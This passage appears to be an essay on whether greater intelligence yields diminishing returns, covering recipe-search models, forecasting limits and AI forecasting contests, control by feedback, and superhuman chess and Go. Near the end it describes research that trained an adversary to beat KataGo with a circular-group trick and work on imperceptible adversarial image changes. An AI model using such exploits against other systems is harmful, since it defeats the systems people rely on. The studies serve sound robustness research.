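If the qualities follow an exponential distribution, in which very good recipes are exponentially rare, the best of *K* recipes tried is about ln *K* times as good as the average. The best of a thousand is about 6.9 times as good, the best of a million 13.8 times, and the best of a billion 20.7 times, so each further gain of 6.9 takes a thousand times as many recipes. Jones also shows that after *K* tries, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1 in *K*, whatever the distribution, which is a severe form of the fishing-out effect.

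But a cook with *N* ingredients can include or leave out each one, which makes 2^*N* recipes. The logarithm of 2^*N* is about 0.69*N*, so the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients.

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Best recipe compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7 times |
| 20 | about a million | 14 times |
| 40 | about a trillion | 28 times |
| 80 | about a million billion billion | 55 times |

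Doubling the number of ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe, and this growth can continue as long as new ingredients keep coming. A new idea can itself become an ingredient, so the search can add to the ingredients available.

Jones finds some support for this in patents. If valuable new ideas were rare but large, a constant number each year could sustain steady growth, but if they are small improvements drawn from ever more combinations, the yearly number has to rise. The numbers of patents and scientific publications have risen substantially, though this evidence is suggestive at best because the counts also depend on how strongly people are rewarded for patenting and publishing. Other research that Jones cites finds that the share of American patents based on a new combination of technologies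 rose from about half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades.

The model doesn't prove that useful ideas are unlimited. If recipes have a maximum quality, adding ingredients can't raise the best one past it. If very good recipes are rarer than in the exponential case, as with a bell curve, the quality of the best one grows roughly with the square root of the number of ingredients, so doubling it takes about four times as many ingredients.

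Researchers also have to find the good recipes. Adding a 41st ingredient creates about a trillion new recipes, and trying one every second would take 35,000 years. In Jones's model, researchers automatically learn the quality of all the recipes for each ingredient they process. In an earlier model by the economist Martin Weitzman, the limit is people's capacity to process the combinations.

Intelligence could make a large difference at this point. A cook who realises that chicken and ice cream never go together can reject every recipe that contains both, which is a quarter of the total. With 40 ingredients, that saves about 275 billion trials. Jones's model rules out such insights because its random draws are independent, so a cook learns nothing about the next recipe from one that fails. In the real world, people can usually learn something from failures, so his model probably understates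 what a good reasoner could gain.

### New instruments

Some ingredients of new ideas come from observing the world in new ways. Kepler could replace the planets' circular orbits with ellipses because he had Tycho Brahe's unusually accurate observations. Older data was too crude to show the pattern, so with only that data he might have had no reason to give up the circles.

A new instrument, like the better scanner in the doctor's case, supplies data that nobody had before. The fishing-out effect then starts over in the new data, where some discoveries may be easy.

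Instruments can also be slow and expensive to build. Luuk (2026) notes in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. Better reasoning in 1964 could perhaps have brought the detection forward, but physicists would still have needed to build a particle collider.

### Choosing what to test next

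Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, offers a model in which more intelligence brings a strictly limited gain. A searcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *p* would lead to progress if tested. With probability *s*, her skill, she picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise she picks one at random. The chance that her next test leads to progress is therefore

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

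The speed-up from extra skill is the more skilled searcher's chance of making progress on a test divided by the less skilled searcher's chance. Suppose 5% of the hypotheses are productive. A searcher with a skill of 0.9 makes progress on 90.5% of her tests, and one with a skill of 0.1 on 14.5%, so the first is about 6.2 times as fast. If half of the hypotheses are productive, the figures are 95% and 55%, and the speed-up is only about 1.7. As the productive share approaches zero, the speed-up for these two searchers approaches its maximum of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

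Luuk also ran simulations with 100 real hypotheses, some of which the searcher could test only after confirming others. Most versions also included dead ends. The table gives the average time each searcher needed to find everything she could. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100.

| Version | Skill 0.1 | Skill 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts already known, no duds | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
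| Most facts already known, three duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Few facts known, nine duds per real hypothesis, digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Few facts known, nine duds per real hypothesis, physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

Skill helped most where most ideas were bad, because a skilled searcher could avoid testing the bad ones. The searcher still had to run the tests that progress required. Even a perfect searcher needed 902 units with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital ones. When Luuk added compulsory delays at ten important steps, the speed-up fell from 8.6 to 2.8 with digital tests and from 8.9 to 5.5 with physical tests.

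The floor set by necessary tests is the model's most convincing result. Drug trials have such a floor because researchers must wait for patients' bodies to respond, unless they find an early sign that predicts the outcome. The ceiling of 9 is much less convincing because it comes from the skill levels Luuk chose for the two searchers. Comparing skills of 0.9 and 0.009 raises it to 100, and nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale.

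Skill in the model also stays the same however hard the problem is. A searcher with a skill of 0.1 picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time, whether the pool contains ten hypotheses or ten billion. Real researchers probably do worse as the pool grows and the good ideas become less obvious. If a much more intelligent searcher's skill fell more slowly, her advantage would keep growing as problems got harder.

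The simulation also limits the gain from intelligence by assuming a fixed pool of hypotheses. Confirming one hypothesis can make others testable, but all of them were in the simulation from the start. The searchers cannot think of a hypothesis that the programmer left out, or combine two discoveries into a third, as in Jones's model. They therefore all end up with roughly the same discoveries, and intelligence can only change how soon they make them. The model cannot be used to test whether a smarter mind could find things that a less intelligent one never would.

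The assumption of equal test times matters just as much. Luuk calls it the model's strongest and accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, though developing and checking them would take time. Suppose the skilled searcher in the physical version spends 200 units building an instrument that cuts each test from 100 units to 10. She finishes in about 298 units instead of 979, which is 29 times as fast as the ordinary searcher and far above the supposed ceiling. If she shares the instrument once it is ready, the ordinary searcher finishes about 1,075 units after she began building it. She is then 3.6 times as fast, although both finish much sooner than they would have without the instrument.

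## Chance, chaos and missing data

A test can reveal how the world is now, but many of the questions people most want answered are about the future, such as where a storm will land, whether a government will fall or how a child will do at school. Premise 4 looks strongest for these questions, because there may be nothing for a better mind to find. Prediction can fail for three reasons other than a lack of intelligence.

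- The world may be random. As far as physicists know, nothing inside a radioactive atom determines whether it will decay in the next hour.
- The system may be chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. A pinball obeys simple laws, but a slight error in its starting position soon becomes a large one.
- Nobody may have collected the data, such as the biopsy result that would tell apart two growths that look identical on a scan.

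Too little computing power can also make data look random, as with the generator string, but a strong enough mind could overcome that.

More intelligence doesn't help predict truly random events. Better measurement helps with chaos, though slowly, while missing data may only require a test such as a biopsy. These causes can also combine. Suppose each bounce multiplies the error in a pinball's position by five. An error the width of an atom would grow to about 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, nearly the width of the ball. Heat and quantum effects blur positions at around the atomic scale, so chaos can amplify microscopic randomness until it is visible.

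### Irreducible for whom?

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecast is *q*, then

*expected score* = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is irreducible error, and only the second depends on skill. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, one who says 80% has 0.22, and one who says 50% has 0.25. Total ignorance worsens the expected score by only 0.04, so a large difference in skill can produce a tiny difference in scores.

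But the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half of these 70% events really have a 95% chance and the other half 45%, and someone finds a sign that tells them apart. The best possible average score then falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. Some of the error that was irreducible with the old data came from missing information. So unless error comes from real randomness, it is irreducible only with particular data, and better data could reduce it.

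### What a thousandfold improvement buys

For a chaotic system, a simple rule connects the precision of a measurement with the length of a useful forecast:

*horizon* = *doubling time* × log₂(*largest acceptable error* / *initial error*)

If errors double every two days and the initial error is 1/32 of the largest acceptable one, the forecast is useful for ten days. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds 2 × log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days, and a million times more precisely adds about 40.

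In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this logarithmic relationship to argue that intelligence has diminishing returns wherever a system is chaotic. They intend the argument to hold even for a mind with unlimited computing power, because instruments have finite precision, theories are approximate, and outside forces always disturb the system a little. They accept that a superintelligence might still predict a chaotic system's statistics. A climate scientist, for example, can predict how hot a typical July will be in 2040 without knowing the weather on any one day. But sometimes the statistics also change chaotically, and then this kind of prediction may fail too.

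The logarithmic rule may overstate how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist known for the "butterfly effect", argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. If so, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less than the one before. For example, if the first halving added two days and each later one added 80% as much as the one before, even endless halvings would add only ten days in total. Lawfare quotes Lorenz's conclusion that precise, very-long-range forecasting "would seem to be nonexistent".

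### The weather horizon

Heninger and Johnson put the practical limit of weather forecasting at about ten days, after which simulations do worse than the historical averages for the same place. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit at about 15 days, when forecasts become random. The useful range has grown by roughly one day per decade over recent decades. Heninger and Johnson guess that progress has been steady because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

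So far, AI has mostly improved forecasts within those two weeks. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that Price and colleagues described in 2024, forecasts up to 15 days ahead. It beat the leading European physics-based system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

In 2025, Vonich and Hakim searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast, another DeepMind model, its best forecasts for 2020. With those conditions, errors at ten days fell by 86%, and forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. The search relied on knowing how the weather had turned out, so it can't be used to forecast next month's weather. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, its errors fell by at most 21%, so much of the improvement probably came from cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes.

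AI models may also be a poor tool for finding the limit. Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the very fast early growth of tiny errors, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the atmosphere is predictable without limit. The true limit may be somewhat longer than two weeks, but this work gives no reason to think a smarter forecaster could say whether it will rain on a given day next year.

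### Forecasting world events

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that this kind of limit also applies to human affairs. In the passage Noahpinion quotes, they attribute the irreducible error to the randomness of the events themselves. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and this prediction is the clearest test of their view.

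A low ceiling already had some support. In a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film takings. In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, for example by capping salaries to even out the teams. Markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.04 Brier points on sport, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, beat it by 0.13. World events are therefore much more predictable than sport, though this doesn't show how much better forecasts could get. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

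Since 2024, Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters by giving both groups some of the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. The table shows how the bot team scored against the professionals. A score of zero would mean that they did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
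| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The ten professionals still did well individually. Four beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

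Other comparisons are more favourable to AI. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in an open contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often need judgement about one-off events. But the institute had last collected superforecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate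 from them. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

The market questions may also be a weak test, because the forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that none of them, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price once he allowed for the number of tests. Someone who copied the price would have done about as well as the best of them.

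A market price can be hard to beat without being close to the limit of what can be predicted, though a defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could take the difficulty as a sign that the limit is low. Some traders do beat prices. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the AI forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is an extreme case, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and luck may have contributed.

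Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with trained humans but not clearly passed them. It is much less secure than it was a year ago, though. If professionals are close to the limit, the bots' scores should now level off near zero. The small change between spring and summer 2026 fits that, but it also fits continued slow improvement. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that he now thinks they are close.

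These contests also leave out some of the most useful forecasts. The cup covers only four months, while governments often need to look years ahead. Many decisions depend on conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. People may also be further from the limit of what can be predicted on such questions, because they get less practice with clear results.

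### Poor feedback or real uncertainty

The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary human error is mostly irreducible. Suppose the regular forecasters' errors had come only from chaos and had doubled every six days. Extending the horizon by 240 days would then have required halving the initial error 40 times, with data about a trillion times more precise. The superforecasters read much the same news as everyone else, so most of the difference must have come from better use of it.

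Human performance also depends on how well people can learn from their mistakes. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a comparison of professions by James Shanteau. Those that perform well include weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants, while those that perform badly include stock brokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right. An intelligence analyst may wait years to learn whether a warning was justified, or may never find out.

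Bad performance in such a profession may therefore reflect poor training conditions. AI forecasters can partly escape these conditions, because their developers can give them only the information available before a past event, have them forecast it, and repeat the exercise with different instructions. A person who remembers the outcome can't practice this way. But if the event was mostly a matter of chance, practice won't help the AI either.

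### Predicting a child's life

Predictions about individual lives have been much less successful. The Fragile Families study has followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues turned it into a contest and published the results in 2020. They gave researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

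- the child's school grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- the family's material hardship
- whether the family had been evicted
- whether the main carer had lost a job
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training.

Contestants could see the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept back the rest and used a set that nobody had seen for the final scores. The score was

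*R*² = 1 − (*squared error of the predictions*) / (*squared error of guessing the average*)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. Of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions, the best scored about 0.2 on grades and material hardship and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means it was 2.5% smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the most complicated entries. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to what happened, so the teams had probably found much the same patterns.

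This result is weaker evidence for a low ceiling than it seems, because the contestants had nearly 13,000 variables but only about 2,100 families to learn from. With so few families, a complicated pattern could be real and still be impossible to distinguish from coincidence.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to look for the causes of prediction error, which they divided into two parts. Learning error comes from having too few examples or an unsuitable method. The other part would remain even with the best possible use of the variables, because important events happened after the last survey, or because the surveys missed important factors or measured them crudely. For instance, a parent might die when the child is 12, or a neighbour might help with homework every afternoon.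 They conclude that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large data sets.

Their explanation supports premise 4 if "there" means the survey data, but it gives less support to the idea that children's lives are random. A researcher who knew about the neighbour could make a better prediction, and one who checked on the families every year would not have to forecast six years ahead. The contest gave everyone the same answers to the same questions, so it couldn't measure what a better researcher would have asked.

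### Three frames of a falling apple

Contestants with thousands of variables learned little, but Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence could learn a lot from very little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the stars begin to flicker in a code that occasionally carries a video frame from another universe. People on Earth, who are much cleverer than we are and have years to think about each frame, work out the other universe's physics and eventually outwit the beings who sent the message. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

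A physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He argues that it could not, because the images don't contain the necessary evidence. Newton's theory explains the fall just as well as general relativity and is simpler. Many even simpler theories also explain it, since a few frames give a viewer no reason to assume that apples attract each other or that planets exist.

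A rough calculation supports titotal. At 30 frames per second, gravity makes the apple fall about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. Einstein's theory would change that figure by roughly one part in a billion, or about a tenth of the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the camera is about a hundred million times too coarse to show the difference.

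Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration, not that it would be the leading theory. That claim is hard to deny but weak, because Solomonoff's predictor gives every computable theory some weight before any data arrive. If general relativity takes 200 bits more to describe than Newton's theory, the predictor will give Newton's more weight until the data favour general relativity by 200 bits. The three frames may contain millions of bits, but nearly all of them describe things like the apple's colour and the shape of the grass.

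Someone who already knows a lot can learn much more from sparse data. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune within one degree of it. He could do this because he had Newton's law and decades of observations. Today's AI systems also start with most of what people have written about physics, so their situation is closer to Le Verrier's than to that of a mind that has seen only three images of the apple.

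In another 2023 post, *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons*, titotal argues that even a mind that knows the laws of physics often can't calculate their consequences exactly. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a material, but they can solve it exactly only for tiny systems. On a grid with ten points in each direction, an exact description of ten electrons takes 10^30 numbers. Scientists therefore use approximations, which can be badly wrong about basic properties, such as whether a material conducts electricity well. To check the predictions, they make the material and test it, and titotal expects that an AI would have to do the same.

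This is a good argument against designing complex machines by thought alone, but a weaker one for a limit near the human level, because better approximations may exist. Training AlphaFold produced one for proteins, although it required many laboratory measurements.

### Limits for any mind

Genewein and colleagues list six fundamental limits that would prevent a superintelligence from being all-knowing or all-powerful. The table below gives an example of each limit and something it leaves possible.

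| Limit | Example | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy | Computers much faster than brains |
| Real time | A trial takes as long as the patients' bodies take to respond | Choosing better trials and running many at once |
| Handling matter | Building takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are impossible | Better designs and faster factories |
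| Ignorance | Every measurement has finite precision | Better instruments |
| Complexity | Some problems take too many steps in the worst case | Good approximate answers in ordinary cases |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop | Answers for many particular programs |

Some of these limits are very far away. Bremermann's limit, an estimate of the fastest possible computation, is about 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram of matter. At a million bits per position, a one-kilogram computer running at that speed could look at every legal chess position within seconds. Nobody knows how to build anything close to it, but the physical limit on chess skill is clearly not near the human level.

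Limits on measurement and the time experiments take matter much sooner. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the weather, living things, economies and societies may be impossible to simulate well enough, so researchers would have to run an experiment and wait for the result. They also point out that a list like this doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

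Sotala reaches a similar conclusion from research on human expertise. He thinks experts rely largely on recognising familiar patterns and mentally simulating what might happen, and that AI could do both better than people. He accepts that prediction has real limits, but says this doesn't imply that humans are particularly close to them. He concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

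### Control without prediction

It may be possible to control a situation even when prediction fails completely. Sotala retells the story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant did not know that the house had a basement, let alone that the fire was in it, but he felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards. He got his crew out without predicting the collapse, because he noticed that his expectations had failed and acted quickly.

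Engineers call this kind of correction feedback, and a simple calculation shows how much it helps. Suppose a machine's distance from its target doubles every minute, and chance then adds a push of up to one unit. Without feedback, the machine could be a million units off after 20 minutes, in an unpredictable direction. Now suppose a controller measures the distance every minute to within 0.1 units and cancels what it measures. The remaining 0.1 doubles to 0.2, and the next push brings the distance to at most 1.2. The same thing happens every minute, so the machine never gets further than 1.2 units from its target.

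This takes surprisingly little information. Control theorists have proved that a controller of such a system needs only slightly more than one bit per doubling time. But it needs that information promptly. If the controller in the example acted only every ten minutes, the machine could drift more than 1,100 units away between actions.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly describes living things as surviving by constantly correcting for disturbances. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who saw achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. A body, for example, can keep its temperature near 37 degrees without forecasting the weather.

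Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay made this objection. One pointed out that an expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it and away from the more chaotic parts of the table. People also deal with weather by building houses that can withstand whatever comes. Another reader argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a small push can have a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity to send an old spacecraft to a comet with little fuel. It made small, well-timed changes to the spacecraft's path, and the gravity of the Earth and Moon magnified their effect.

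A thermostat controls a room's temperature with hardly any intelligence, but intelligence matters more when the right correction is hard to work out. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss researchers reported that a neural network could hold hot plasma in various shapes inside an experimental fusion reactor by adjusting 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second. Smith hopes that AI will control many more phenomena that are too complicated for simple laws but not completely chaotic.

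Feedback also has limits. A controller needs some way to act on the system, and nobody can apply enough force to turn a hurricane. Other people may also be trying to influence the outcome. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks by rolling a die wins, draws and loses equally often on average, even against a superintelligence. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might similarly make people harder to manipulate, since some of their reactions would be unpredictable. One reader replied that people often manipulate one another without being able to predict anyone's exact thoughts. Both points can be true, because someone who can watch a person's reactions and try again doesn't need to foresee each one.

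### Collecting the missing data

A system that can run experiments is not limited to the data it starts with. Suppose there are a million possible explanations for an illness and the existing records fit them all equally well. If each test can rule out half of the remaining explanations, 20 tests are enough to find the right one. Someone who can only check one explanation at a time will need about half a million tests on average. An intelligent experimenter can therefore avoid most of the tests by choosing good ones, as long as tests that rule out about half the possibilities exist. She still has to pay for each test and wait for the result, which is the floor in Luuk's model.

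Experiments can help even with outcomes that nobody can predict. Suppose a city wants to know whether free tutoring improves teenagers' grades. Grades vary between teenagers by 0.7 points (one standard deviation), and tutoring would raise them by 0.1 on average. If the city tutors 2,000 randomly chosen teenagers and compares them with 2,000 others, the expected difference is about 4.5 times the typical error from chance, so the city will almost certainly detect it. Tutoring would account for only about half a percent of the variation in grades, so the city could still offer it to every teenager even though knowing who had received it would hardly improve a forecast for any one of them.

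## Measured room above human performance

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. In most fields nobody can measure it, because nobody knows what the best possible performance is. But where machines have passed the best humans, the headroom is at least as large as the machines' lead.

Premise 3 is close to literally true of draughts, where people left almost no room for improvement. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost fewer than ten games in over forty years. In 2007 the developers of the program Chinook proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so even a flawless machine could have beaten Tinsley only when he made a mistake.

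### Chess

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is *d* points above her opponent's, her expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

*expected score* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts human chess ratings between about 800 for a beginner and 2,800 for a world champion. Programs took roughly forty years to go from 1,300 to 2,800. The human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, from 2014, while rating lists for chess programs put Stockfish, the leading one, above 3,600. The two scales match only loosely, because programs and top players rarely play each other in serious games. If they matched exactly, Stockfish would score about 98% against Carlsen at his best.

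Chess programs kept improving after they surpassed human players. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), a study for METR, cites a test in which every development version of Stockfish plays 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine. Better software alone added about 675 Elo points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year. By the Elo formula, the 2026 version would score 98% against the 2013 version, which was already stronger than any human.

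Frequent draws suggest that the best chess programs may be close to perfect play. In experiments that Tomašev and colleagues published in 2020, AlphaZero drew about 88% of its games against itself with one second per move and about 98% with one minute. Organisers of computer tournaments now usually start games from openings that favour one side, because otherwise nearly every game would be a draw.

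Suppose a perfect player, starting from the normal position, beat today's best program in one game out of ten and drew the rest. Her expected score would be 55%, a lead of only 35 rating points. If she won half the games and drew the other half, her lead would be 191 points. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A perfect player might not even have the highest rating, because many moves preserve a draw and she would have no reason to choose the ones that set traps for weaker opponents.

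### Small edges in contests

A rating measures how often a player beats others, which can change a lot even when the quality of play barely changes. In a simplified game, each side makes 40 moves, the first to blunder loses, and a game without blunders is a draw. The weaker player, who moves first, avoids a blunder on 95% of moves, and the stronger player on 99%. The stronger player wins 77% of the games and loses 15%, so a difference of four percentage points per move produces a rating lead of about 250 points.

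Now suppose the figures are 99.9% and 99.99%. The stronger player makes a tenth as many mistakes, but 96% of the games are draws and her lead is only about 12 points. So an edge helps most when both players still make mistakes and those mistakes can lose them the game.

Many contests outside chess have no draws. If two firms bid for one contract, one of them wins it, perhaps with only a slightly better bid. Even if defenders of diminishing returns are right that a superhuman bidder's plans would be barely better than a good human's, the human could still lose nearly every contract. But the winner's gain would then be mostly the rival's loss, so the world as a whole would not be much better off.

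### Go

Go had much more room above human performance than draughts. On DeepMind's own scale, the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had a rating of 3,739. A version from early 2017 had 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero, later that year, had 5,185. AlphaGo Zero beat the 2016 version by 100 games to 0 and the early 2017 version by 89 to 11.

Handicaps in Go give a more tangible measure. A weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game starts, and professionals traditionally guessed that they would need three or four against a perfect player. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, two stones and won. If that guess was right, two stones is a large part of the gap between the best humans and perfect play, but the professionals made it without having seen superhuman play.

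Professionals have since improved by studying the programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions changed little for decades and then rose after AlphaGo appeared, as players tried more moves that nobody had made before. People could therefore use at least some of the patterns they had missed during centuries of intense competition.

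The programs also have gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it won more than 97% of the games. It got KataGo to form a circular group of stones and then surrounded the group, a danger that KataGo did not detect. Ordinary amateurs can beat this opponent. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program. A player can therefore be far above human level on average and still miss something that a person sees at once.

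### Sex in a retinal photograph

Machines have found some patterns in data that experts had examined for generations. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. They tested it on two further groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. Given photographs from a man and a woman picked at random, the network could tell which was which 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs showed a patient's sex.

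A pattern can be new to science and still add little to what doctors already know from other sources. Doctors rarely need a photograph to find out a patient's sex, for example. In the same study, the network scored 0.70 at predicting which patients would have a heart attack or similar event within five years. A standard risk calculator that uses facts such as age and blood pressure scored about the same, at 0.72.

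Later checks confirmed the finding but showed it was less robust than it first looked. Korot and colleagues (2021) trained another network on about 85,000 photographs. It was right 87% of the time on photographs from the same source and 79% of the time on 252 photographs from a different source. When the centre of the retina was diseased, accuracy fell to 69%.

Delavari and colleagues (2023) then investigated which features the networks were using. They studied pictures of the regions that influenced a network's answer and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They confirmed nine in a second set of photographs and five of those in a third. Male retinas had longer and more branching blood vessels, for example. The researchers taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance, and their accuracy rose substantially.

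### Features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) describes useful patterns that people seem unable to see. Researchers already knew that a change to an image too small for a person to see could make a network call a dog a cat. Many considered this a malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the change added a real sign of cats that people don't notice, and they ran an experiment to test this.

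1. They took a standard set of images in ten categories and chose a new category at random for each image.
2. They changed each image slightly until a trained network put it in the new category.
3. They relabelled the image with the new category. To a person, nearly all the labels were now wrong.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

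If the invisible changes had been meaningless, the new network would have been right about 10% of the time. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 95% after normal training. In a harder version, the new category depended on the old one, so every dog was labeled as the same wrong animal and the visible features were misleading. The network was still right 44% of the time.

Preetum Nakkiran soon showed that there are also changes that fool a network without teaching a new one anything, so some of these errors are malfunctions. Li and colleagues (2023) found that the invisible features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways. The features predict well in one kind of task, but they may depend more on the particular set of photographs and the training method than on what cats are like.

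### Teaching grandmasters

AlphaZero's patterns were easier to pass on. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for candidate concepts, which were directions that separated the plans it chose from weaker ones. They kept a concept only if examples of it improved a weaker, earlier version of the program and it reflected something present in AlphaZero's own games but not in human games.

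Four top grandmasters then tried chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to more puzzles, and tried a new set. All four did better on the new set, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The sample was small, and without a control group, some of the gain may have come from practice. Still, these were among the best players alive, and they appeared to learn something about chess that people had not discovered in centuries of play.

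### Cloud laws

Smith's cloud laws would be harder to teach, because they are supposed to be causal regularities too diffuse for anyone to explain. His main example, on Noahpinion, is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human conversation and made little progress. Language models then learned to converse fluently, though no one could state the rules. He suggests that economics, turbulence and plasma might follow similar laws.

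If he is right, machines could find patterns that even large teams with good tools would miss, contrary to what Chollet claims.

But a pattern can look diffuse simply because nobody has described it well yet. The difference between male and female retinas might have seemed like a cloud law in 2018, but five years later doctors were learning part of it from a short list. The trained ophthalmologists still did not match the network, so the rest of the difference may be a cloud law or may be describable with a longer list.

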